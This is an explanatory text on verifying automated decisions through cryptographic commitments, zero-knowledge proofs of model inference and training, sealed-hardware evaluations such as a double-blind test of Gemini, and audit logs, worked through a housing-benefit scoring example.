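A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything about the secret from the published value. It is binding if the owner can't find a different secret and random number that give the same value. Binding fails if the hash function is weak. An office that used an outdated function such as MD5 might be able to prepare two thresholds and decide later which to reveal.

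The same method works for a program, a set of weights or a claimant's file. With SHA-256, the published value is 32 bytes long, however large the file. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, except that anyone may copy the commitment and nobody has to guard it. The owner must publish the commitment in a way that establishes its date, such as in a newspaper.

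An owner can still commit to nonsense, or refuse to open the commitment when a court asks. Observers would then know that something was wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst, much as US courts may presume that evidence was unfavourable to a party that deliberately destroyed it. They would rather prevent the problem by having the owner prove at the start that the commitment contains a working rule.

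### Applying one fixed rule to everyone

Kroll and colleagues designed their scheme to establish procedural regularity. In the benefit office it would work like this:

1. Before it handles any claims, the office publishes a commitment to its rule, which consists of the program, the weights and the threshold.
2. For each claim, it publishes a commitment to the details it used and another to the result.
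3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed details, gives the committed result. Such a proof convinces a reader that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data.

Every proof refers to the same commitment to the rule, so outsiders who don't know the rule can still see that the office used the same one throughout. If a claimant goes to court, the judge can order the office to open the commitments in her case and compare them with the published values.

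The timing of the commitment matters. Kroll and colleagues imagine a corrupt tax authority that wants to audit particular people, so it guesses what their returns will contain and writes a rule to pick them out. Targeting people this way is much harder if the authority has to commit to its rule long before the returns arrive.

An owner can also prove facts about the rule itself, for example that an applicant's credit score would be the same if her gender were switched in the input. This amounts to running a paired test on real files without showing them to anyone. Like any paired test, it misses discrimination through proxies.

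### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues applied the scheme to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers 50,000 permanent-residence visas a year to people from countries that send relatively few immigrants. The department's software groups applicants by country of birth, puts each group in random order and takes a set number from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners may face reprisals from people who think the winners earned their visas by secretly helping the United States. Programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery.

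Publishing the software would not have removed the suspicion, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same winners. Publishing the applicants' names would have invaded their privacy. If the department had published numbered records instead, an official could have assigned a winning number to a friend after the draw.

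Kroll and colleagues propose that the program calculate all its random choices from a seed, a short random number that the department records. Anyone with the seed, the program and the applications can then reproduce the draw exactly. But whoever chooses the seed can choose the winners, so no single party should control it. The department could make the seed by combining a number it commits to in advance with one drawn at a public ceremony and one taken from the application forms.

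To see why mixing works, suppose each of three sources contributes one digit, and the seed is the last digit of their sum. If the digits are 7, 4 and 5, the sum is 16 and the seed is 6. As long as one digit is truly random and nobody knew it when fixing the others, all ten seeds are equally likely, even if the other two parties colluded. The department could still reorder the applications to put a favoured person in a winning position, so it must also commit to their order before anyone knows the seed.

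Using several sources of randomness is sensible because any one can fail. An employee of an American lottery association secretly installed software on the machine that ran its Hot Lotto draw and used it to buy winning tickets. The public draw of birthdays for the 1969 US military draft turned out to favour some months over others.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the department would prove only that it ran a fair draw among the applications it committed to, and some of those might not belong to real people. If a fake application won, an official could give the visa to anyone. They say fake applications are technically difficult to rule out and point to methods developed for electronic voting.

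### Spot checks on committed decisions

An office that can't produce zero-knowledge proofs can still commit to its decisions and open some of them for an auditor. Suppose the benefit office publishes 50,000 commitments at the end of the year, one per claim, each covering the details it used, the score and the action it took. The auditor picks 300 at random, the office opens them, and she reruns each claim on the certified model. If 1% of the committed decisions are wrong, she finds at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

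The office must publish the commitments before she chooses, or it could correct the 300 records she asks for. She should also count any commitment that the office fails to open as a wrong decision. Otherwise it could claim to have lost the random numbers for exactly the records it wants to hide.

Spot checks are much less likely to catch rare errors. If only 0.1% of decisions are wrong, 300 openings have about a 26% chance of revealing one, and the auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the office cheated just one person, the auditor would have a 0.6% chance of opening that person's record. The claimant doesn't have to rely on the auditor picking her record, because the office can open her commitment to her alone. She could then see which income figure it used and check that the record matches the published list, but she couldn't check the score without the model.

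The method also exposes 300 people's finances to the auditor, who must be able to run the model. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems but need far more computation.

### Turning a calculation into equations

Suppose the scoring model has only two inputs and multiplies each by a secret weight. The claimant's inputs are 9 and 5 and the weights are 6 and 4, so her score in hundredths is 6 × 9 + 4 × 5 = 74. The office writes down every intermediate value, here the products m₁ = 54 and m₂ = 20. With w for the weights, x for the inputs and s for the score, the calculation is correct if three equations hold:

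w₁x₁ − m₁ = 0

w₂x₂ − m₂ = 0

m₁ + m₂ − s = 0

Proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the score is 74 rather than 0.74. Other operations, such as comparisons, need workarounds. To prove that the score s is above 70, the office can show that s − 71 appears in a public table of the numbers from 0 to 29. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) expresses "c is the larger of a and b" as (c − a)(c − b) = 0, plus a table check that neither c − a nor c − b is negative.

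The office then commits to the weights and the intermediate values. A real model may need millions of equations, so the checker doesn't test them one by one. She picks a random number r and combines them. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the left-hand sides of the three equations, she tests whether

e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² = 0

If all three equations hold, the total is zero for every r. Suppose the office falsely reports a score of 64. Then e₃ is 54 + 20 − 64 = 10, and the total is 10r², which is zero only if r is zero. In general, if any of n equations is false, the total can be zero for at most n − 1 values of r. Many proof systems choose r from about 10⁷⁶ values, so even with a billion equations, a false report has practically no chance of passing. The office must commit to its values before it learns r, or it could choose false ones that make the total zero.

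The checker also has to test this total without seeing the secret values in it. The office encodes those values as a polynomial and commits to it in a way that lets the office reveal the polynomial's value at one random point and prove that this value is correct. It adds random masking terms so that what it reveals carries no information about the weights.

A technique called the sumcheck protocol keeps the checker's work small. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe how modern systems use it to check a model layer by layer. Suppose the office claims that h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The exchange goes as follows:

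1. The office adds up the two cases for y but leaves x open, and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 + 9 = 11, and picks a random x, say 5. The expression now equals 37.
2. The office sends h(5, y), which is 11 + 15y. The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 11 + 26 = 37, and picks a random y, say 4. The expression now equals 71.
3. The checker asks for a single value of the original formula, h(5, 4), which the office supplies through its commitment. It is 1 + 10 + 60 = 71, so she accepts.

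Each round halves the number of cases, so a sum over a billion cases takes only 30 rounds. The office doesn't need a live checker if it derives each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far. It can then publish the proof for anyone to check.

The claimant would receive her score, the details the office used and the proof, and a program on her computer could check them against the published commitment to the certified weights. She would still depend on somebody competent having checked the equations. If a programmer had left out the third equation, the office could prove any score it liked. Rounding is another risk, because the equations describe a whole-number version of the model. If the office used the original version for its decisions, a claim close to 0.7 might fall on the other side of the threshold.

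### ZkAudit, an early system for learned models

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system called ZkAudit that covers training as well as use. The model's owner commits to every training example, then proves that each step of training followed the standard procedure and led to the committed weights. An outsider can then propose any calculation on the data and weights as an audit. The owner runs it and publishes the answer with a proof. Without the proof of training, an owner could train the model on other data, then commit to a clean dataset and pass an audit on it.

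The researchers tried this on small image classifiers and a film recommender. At the highest precision, proving one training step on one image took 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The whole-number arithmetic reduced the image classifiers' accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

They estimated the cost of several audits from the price of renting the computers:

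| Audit | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is the recommender suppressing an item? | Compare the item's rank with a random sample of others | $0.42 to place it within 5 percentage points, $10.59 within 1 |
| Does the training data contain a copyrighted image? | Compare it with each of 1,020 training images | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the inputs or settings did? | Train the model twice and compare | $8,456 |

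Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that even the most expensive of these audits costs 0.07% of an average financial audit of a large American company. But their recommender was trained on data from only 6,040 users, and auditing a large company's system would cost far more. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect tampering that happens before the owner commits to the training data.

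### Proofs for larger models

Researchers have since concentrated on proving inference, which means proving that a committed model produced a particular output. The 2024 system zkLLM could do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) in under 15 minutes, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that producing a 183-kilobyte proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds.

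Reported proving times are hard to compare because they depend on the hardware and the length of the text. Qu, Sun and colleagues report in *zkGPT* that their system proves the output of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Sanjaya and colleagues needed 147.7 seconds with the same system for 64 tokens on a 192-core machine. They cut this to 30.6 seconds by splitting the proof into 12 parts that the machine could prepare simultaneously, which is still over 300 times as long as running the model on that machine.

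Methods that reduce the computation needed to run a model don't necessarily reduce the computation needed to generate proofs about it. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that storing GPT-2's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 reduced the proving time only from 104.5 to 102.7 seconds.

The newest systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that handles a model with 32 billion parameters and takes about 0.02 seconds of proving time per token. Per parameter, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from better hardware. The system doesn't yet hide the model's weights, so its proofs are not zero-knowledge. *Sable* also cites FlashProve, which hides the weights and reaches similar speeds on a larger model.

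*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token to produce a proof. At those rates, proving a 500-token answer would take between 10 seconds and seven and a half minutes.

Some researchers have returned to spot checks to save time. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the owner commits to the calculation and then proves it for only a sample of the model's layers. The researchers ran this on a model with 70 billion parameters, though only once. If an owner tampered with one of 80 layers, a checker who sampled 8 would miss the change nine times out of ten. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* opens selected parts of a committed calculation and takes only milliseconds, but each check reveals some of the weights.

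*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of inference as a product, and judged that the method needed more research to work for the largest models. The benefit office has a much easier task. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, about six million times as many as a scoring model with 20 inputs, so the computation required should not by itself prevent the office from proving its scores.

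### Proofs of training and fairness

Proving how a model was trained is harder because the proof has to cover every training step. A system called Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, so proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees and is common in scoring models like the benefit office's. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove that a company used only permitted data when it adapted an existing language model.

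Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid most of the computation by not proving the training. The owner commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the owner proves how well the model does on them. This can't show which data the owner trained the model on. The times they report are sums of separate measurements on made-up numbers, and they have not yet timed a complete proof.

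| System | What the owner proves | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 kB |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | 882 s | 1.6 MB |
| zkComposer | GPT-2's output for 64 tokens | 124 million | 30.6 s | 269 kB |
| Liang and colleagues | Performance on 512 tokens of test text | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 17–20 MB |
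| zkLLM | A language model's output | 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB |

An owner could prove a model's demographic parity gap by proving its output for everyone in a test set, but this is slow and the result holds only for those people. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and statistics about the two groups, such as the difference between their averages on each input. Suppose a model is a weighted sum that adds 0.02 for every past address, and migrants average one more address than other claimants but are otherwise the same. Their average score must then be 0.02 higher, whoever the individuals are.

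For neural networks, the method gives an upper limit on unfairness rather than an exact figure, so a model may be fairer than that limit indicates. The method took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 343,000 seconds for an earlier method on a network with 62,000 parameters. They suggest taking the group statistics from a census, but people who claim housing benefit may differ from the general population, in which case the limit might not hold for them.

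### What a valid proof leaves open

The office could produce an equally valid proof if its threshold were 0.07, or if its rule added 0.1 to every score from one district. Since the rule is secret, claimants might never find out unless somebody thought to ask for a proof about the threshold or the treatment of districts. The question also has to be exact. In a talk about the scheme, Kroll pointed out that laws are often ambiguous because making them precise would be politically and practically infeasible, so people later dispute what they allow, for example in court. An office can't prove that it avoids "unjustified discrimination" until somebody chooses a measure of it, and the COMPAS dispute showed that reasonable measures can conflict.

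A commitment fixes an income figure but doesn't show that the figure is true. The claimant can catch an error in her own file if the office opens it to her, but she can't check anyone else's. The tax office could digitally sign each income figure, so that the benefit office could prove that its inputs carried valid signatures. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that each person sign their own record in training data, though they leave open how to do this efficiently.

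Luck and colleagues also show that a model's owner who knew the test data in advance could obtain a valid proof of over 99% accuracy for a model that was right less than 30% of the time on new cases of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

Their remedy is for the owner to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test cases. Liang and colleagues follow the same order. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5% could test the model on 10,000 fresh cases and pass it if it gets no more than 7% of them wrong. She would then have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a model whose true error rate was above 9%. This wouldn't help if she tested for the wrong thing. For example, the developers of the health-care model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have proved that it predicted costs accurately for both Black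 and White patients.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only the answer to a question, but several answers together can reveal private information. Suppose an auditor asks how many people in the training data were recorded as having committed fraud, and the office proves that the number is 312. She then asks for the number without one particular claimant, and the office proves that it is 311. Together, the two answers reveal that the claimant was recorded as having committed fraud. Revealing exact scores carries a similar risk, with or without proofs, because 21 scores could be enough to reconstruct a formula that computes a weighted sum of 20 inputs.

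The office can limit the number of questions, round its answers or add random noise to them. It can also refuse a question, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect owners to refuse audits that would simply reveal the training data. But an owner who may refuse any question can also refuse embarrassing ones, so somebody else has to decide which refusals are legitimate.

The owner has to cooperate at every stage. The office must commit in advance, have its model rewritten as equations and pay for the computation. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists the need for cooperation and the amount of computation as the main drawbacks of cryptographic audits. Sealed processors can reduce the computation, but the claimant would then have to trust the company that made the chip.

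## Running an audit inside sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof hides the owner's model from the auditor, but the owner still sees the auditor's test cases, because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof. Suppose the benefit office's auditor tests the vendor's model on 400 old claims whose right answers she knows. Once the vendor has seen those claims, it can adjust the next version of the model to get them right, so she will need a new set for her next audit.

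Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. The auditor needs to run the vendor's weights. The vendor wants to know what she will do with them, which could reveal her test. Test questions for language models can also leak by accident, because companies train on huge collections of text that may come to include them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models. According to Bucknall and colleagues, fear of leakage is one reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, and not on the version whose questions nobody outside had seen.

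A trusted execution environment offers a way out, because both sides can send their secrets to a machine that neither can look into.

### How a sealed audit works

The processor's maker builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time a trusted execution environment (or "enclave") starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The company that runs the server can copy the memory but can't read it.

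An audit of the benefit office's model could go like this:

1. The vendor and the auditor agree on a program that will load the model and the test claims, run the test and release one result. Each of them builds the program from its source code and computes the hash.
2. One of them starts the program in an enclave on a rented server. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the audit program, the system records its hash.
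3. The enclave generates a public key and a private key, and the private key never leaves it. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the public key and a random number that the auditor has just supplied. This report is the attestation. The random number shows that it is not a copy of an old one.
4. The vendor and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hashes with those they expected. If everything matches, the vendor uses the enclave's public key to send its weights encrypted, and the auditor does the same with her claims.
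5. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the result with a second signed statement, which ties the result to the hashes of the weights, the test program and the claims. It then shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

The public key has to be inside the signed report. Otherwise the server's operator could show both parties a genuine report, give them its own key, and read whatever they sent. The first step also works only if building the same source code always produces an identical file. Trask and colleagues point out that otherwise a user can see that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one.

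The agreed program must also limit what leaves the enclave, since an auditor could write test code that hides the weights in the result. A result given as a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits of information. A language model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each contains 32 billion bits, so a single percentage reveals practically nothing about them. A program that released exact scores could still reveal the benefit office's much smaller formula.

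### A prototype on ordinary processors

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind at the University of Cambridge. They used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) usually used for language models. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights stored in 4 bits each to save memory, on 500 prompts from each of three public tests, covering multiple-choice questions, summarising and toxic conversations. They compared the enclave run with runs of the same model on an unsealed CPU and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

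| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%. It roughly doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. Most of the rest of the cost came from using a CPU, on which 100,000 tokens took about 15 hours, compared with 8 minutes on the GPU. In total, the sealed test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU test. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the unsealed CPU.)

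The lower accuracy in the enclave came partly from compressing the weights, so an audit of a compressed model may not describe the full one. Schnabl and colleagues let the owner compress the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. The statement proves that the smaller model came from the original, but not that it behaves the same way.

After the audit, the enclave publishes its signed result in a public log, and users can send questions to a model running in another enclave. Each answer comes with a statement that links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit result. The claimant could receive such a statement for her 0.74, which would show that the certified model produced it from the details on file. But the office would then have to run its everyday service in enclaves, as well as the audit.

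Because the test is secret, neither the vendor nor the public can judge whether its questions are good. In this design, the auditor first agrees on the test code and data with a regulator.

### Faster tests on graphics processors

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times the normal cost. Later measurements show much less overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that sealing Nvidia's GPUs slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7%, and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found a slowdown of just under 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs. The GPU computes at full speed, and the slowdown comes from encrypting the data that passes between it and the CPU.

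Sealing the hardware slows a model more when an auditor reads its internal signals. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran on hardware from Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma's own company. The model, GLM-5.1, has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight GPUs. Sealing slowed it by 6.7% in normal use and by 33.4% when the auditor's tool copied out activations.

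Normally the CPU sends one instruction per token and the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations. A tool that copies activations has to interrupt that sequence at every layer, so the CPU must issue hundreds of instructions, each of which has to cross the encrypted link. The tool is slow even without sealing. In another set of timings, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and sealing. An auditor who can accept the slowdown from reading activations can therefore probably accept the further slowdown from doing it in an enclave.

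This would give auditors something close to the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues proposed. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the hardware is ready for production use, but somebody still has to build and test the layer that would show auditors internal signals without exposing the weights.

### Google's double-blind test

In August 2026, Google announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which neither Google nor the testers saw the other's material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a company's secret, advanced model. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts that the industry body MLCommons had never shown to any model, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used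 its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

Both tests used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined that manages what each side submits and approves. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried PySyft on public material, namely GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says this trial gave useful feedback on missing features but did not protect any real secrets.

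The 2026 partners had to protect secret code as well as secret data. Google did not want to reveal how it runs Gemini, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it scores answers. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code, provided that those parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as a function that adds two arrays of numbers. If no function on the list can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't either.

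Google could not fully meet this condition. Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected or restricted, but accepted the test anyway. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google, the company it was trying to hide its prompts from, more than the design intends.

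Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. They report no scores, and their figure of less than 5% overhead comes from an earlier Nvidia article, not from the pilot. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can carry out the procedure, but it provides no evidence about how safe Gemini is. They say legal agreements and code review had replaced computing as the main bottleneck.

### Sending questions to data that stays with its owner

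PySyft also supports a simpler arrangement in which the data stays on the owner's servers. A researcher writes an analysis, the owner approves it, the owner's computers run it, and the researcher receives only the answer.

Approval alone doesn't stop a researcher from combining answers to identify someone, as with the fraud counts of 312 and 311. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each answer. The owner chooses a number ε, and the noise must be large enough that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. For a simple count, suitable noise has an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the answers are off by about 10 on average, so a researcher can't reliably tell a true count of 312 from one of 311.

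Each question uses up part of a total called the privacy budget. With a budget of 1, the researcher can ask ten questions at ε = 0.1. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of a million people but can make a count of 50 useless, so an auditor studying a small minority gets the least reliable answers.

OpenMined tested this arrangement with the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, internet companies and campaign groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. Jacinda Ardern and Emmanuel Macron announced the alliance's Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes in September 2022, with New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter as partners, according to the UK government's page *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) dates the first phase to 2023.

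OpenDP reports that LinkedIn let outside researchers query about 70 million rows of data, each recording the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required differential privacy and set the privacy budget. The researchers asked how LinkedIn's algorithms distributed job postings across industries. At the video site Dailymotion, they asked how different algorithms handled potentially suggestive content.

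OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly than Dailymotion's, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. The cause is unclear, since a few videos might dominate any video site because most people like them. The researchers also could not have studied the rest of a LinkedIn user's feed, because the data covered only the top post. And they had to trust both companies that the data was genuine and complete, because approved queries cannot verify this.

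Many of the problems OpenMined lists from its pilots were mundane, such as connecting to a company without opening new holes in its firewall, reconciling different organisations' security rules, and keeping the system working when partners update their software at different times. Researchers also have to write code for data they have never seen. PySyft can give them mock data to practise on, but it may lack the errors and odd cases in the real data.

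### What the parties still have to trust

Both sides of an audit run inside an enclave must still trust the chip maker. If its signing keys leaked, a forger could produce valid attestations for programs that never ran. The lowest layers of a chip's software are also secret, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same layers, and an operator can't alter them to target one victim.

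The agreed program can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review that found 28 issues, eight of them serious, in an enclave system. In one case, the system loaded some settings after computing the hash, so an insider could have changed its behaviour without changing the attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that an attestation is only as reliable as the list of expected hashes it is checked against, which somebody has to keep up to date.

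Finally, the parties have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers showed that physical attacks could defeat the protection in Intel's and AMD's processors and, SecurityWeek reported, compromise Nvidia's as well. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its design does not cover physical attacks. Intel likewise says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protection does not cover attacks of this type. A vendor could therefore tamper with a server in its own building, which makes an attestation from that server weak evidence. The auditor would do better to insist on a data centre that neither side controls.

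Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers. This makes a false result less likely but a leak of the model's weights more likely. Suppose each of three makers' enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker must break all three to fake every result, and the chance that all three can be broken is about 0.01%. Stealing the weights requires breaking only one, which raises the chance to about 14%.

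### Enclaves compared with zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on a chip maker or on who keeps the server, but they are far slower.

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 0–7% slower than normal on GPUs, or about a third slower when reading activations | About 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token to produce a proof |
| Model size in published tests | 744 billion parameters | Tens of billions, in some cases without hiding the weights or proving every layer |
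| What users must trust | The chip maker, the people with access to the machine and the agreed program | The cryptography and the equations that describe the model |
| Does the owner see the test? | No | Yes |

The benefit office's model is so small that speed hardly matters. The claimant would be better off with a zero-knowledge proof to verify her score of 0.74, because the office already has her file and the proof is valid no matter who controls the server. The auditor needs the enclave because she wants to reuse her 400 test claims next year and must keep the office from seeing them.

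## Tracing a result back through logs and records

A proof or an attestation can show the claimant that the certified model gives 0.74 for the details on her file, but not who typed in her income, who chose the threshold or why an investigator stopped her payment. She can learn this only if the office recorded it at the time, because staff forget and vendors replace their software.

Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* sets a demanding standard for such records because it counts a system's creation and purpose as part of traceability. Under that standard, the benefit office's records would cover the design choices behind the model, the data the vendor trained it on, each version of the program and its settings, each run, and the decisions officials made before and after it.

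Software can record runs automatically, but someone has to write down the reason for choosing a setting such as 0.7. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes storing human decisions in the same log as technical events. When an official approves a new model or waives a normal check, the log would record the person's name, the reason and the versions the decision applies to. An auditor could then see whether the approval came before or after the release.

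Record-keeping also affects the people whose work it records. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners in *Accountability Capture* (2025) and found that record-keeping was widespread but some employees resisted it. An investigator who has to give a reason for every stopped payment might paste in the same sentence each time.

### What one log entry needs

Kroll advises organisations to decide what kind of review they need to support and choose their records to suit it. Suppose the claimant complains in October about her referral in March. The table uses invented values to show what an auditor would want to find in the log.

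| Field | Entry for this claim | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and run number | Claim 20817, run 1 | Nobody can tell which of several runs led to the referral |
| Time | 12 March, 10:42 | The auditor can't match the run to that day's settings and staff |
| Input as received | Monthly income 1,900, rent 850, household of three, four past addresses | The file may have changed since, so a rerun may use different figures |
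| Source of each input | Caseworker copied the income from a tax statement | The auditor may find a wrong figure but not how the mistake happened |
| Model version | Hash of version 3.2 | If a rerun gives another score, the cause could be a new model or a false log |
| Rule version and threshold | Rule 7, refer above 0.70 | Nobody can tell whether 0.74 was high enough for a referral |
| Score | 0.74 | The auditor has nothing to compare a rerun with |
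| Human action | Investigator 12 stopped payment on 14 March at 9:15; reason given: "high score" | The log shows a referral but not who withheld the money, or why |

An auditor can sometimes fill a gap in a log from another record. For example, if the log omits the model version but the vendor keeps a dated list of releases, the auditor may be able to work out the version from the time of the run. This doesn't work if the vendor was introducing a new version gradually and two versions were in use on the same day.

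Storing full inputs creates a second copy of people's financial information. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the main log and keeping the details in a separate log that fewer people can open. The office must still keep those details because an auditor can use a hash to check a copy of the input, but not to recreate it.

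### Reconstructing the claimant's score

With these fields, the auditor can work through the case in October:

1. She finds the entry and checks that nobody has altered it since March.
2. She compares the recorded inputs with the claimant's own papers. The log has an income of 1,900, but the claimant's payslips show 1,600. The source field shows that a caseworker copied the figure from last year's tax statement.
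3. She loads the model file whose hash matches the entry and runs it on the recorded inputs. It gives 0.74, as the log says.
4. She changes only the income, to 1,600, and runs the model again. The score is 0.66, so the office would not have referred the claim if it had used the correct figure.
5. She looks up the approval of rule 7 and finds the committee that set the threshold. The office's case files also show that the investigator first opened the claimant's file on 20 March, six days after stopping the payment.

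The office now has a data-entry mistake to correct, and it has to explain why an investigator stopped a payment without reading the file.

The auditor would probably have missed the mistake without a record of the input as received. If the caseworker had corrected the income in April and the office had kept only the current figure, the auditor's rerun would have given 0.66 while the log showed 0.74. She could not have told whether the input had been wrong, the vendor had supplied the wrong model file, or somebody had falsified the score.

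The evidence in this case is spread across the tax office, the vendor and the benefit office. Bekavac and Mayer cite research on "decision provenance", which holds that accountability requires following data across organisations as well as inspecting the model. But the vendor may refuse to share its training records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes that the vendor publish a signed reference to each record, with a hash and a few harmless details such as the version number. An auditor could then check that the office's model is linked to a particular training record without reading it. She would still have to read the record to find out what was in the training data.

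### Why a rerun may give a different result

Some inputs come from data that keeps changing. If the model counts other claims from the same address, a rerun in October will use October's count unless the log contains the count used in March. Different processors may also add numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of a score. For the benefit office, that change would matter only if a score were almost exactly 0.7.

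Language models are harder to rerun because they often choose words at random. Under the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of checks for AI systems, operators should log inputs and outputs. If results are partly random and somebody needs to reproduce them, operators should also store the model's intermediate values or justify not doing so. They can use these values to test whether saving the random seed is enough to repeat the calculation. The seed may not be enough, since Cai and colleagues found that commercial services' outputs never exactly matched those of local copies, even with randomness switched off.

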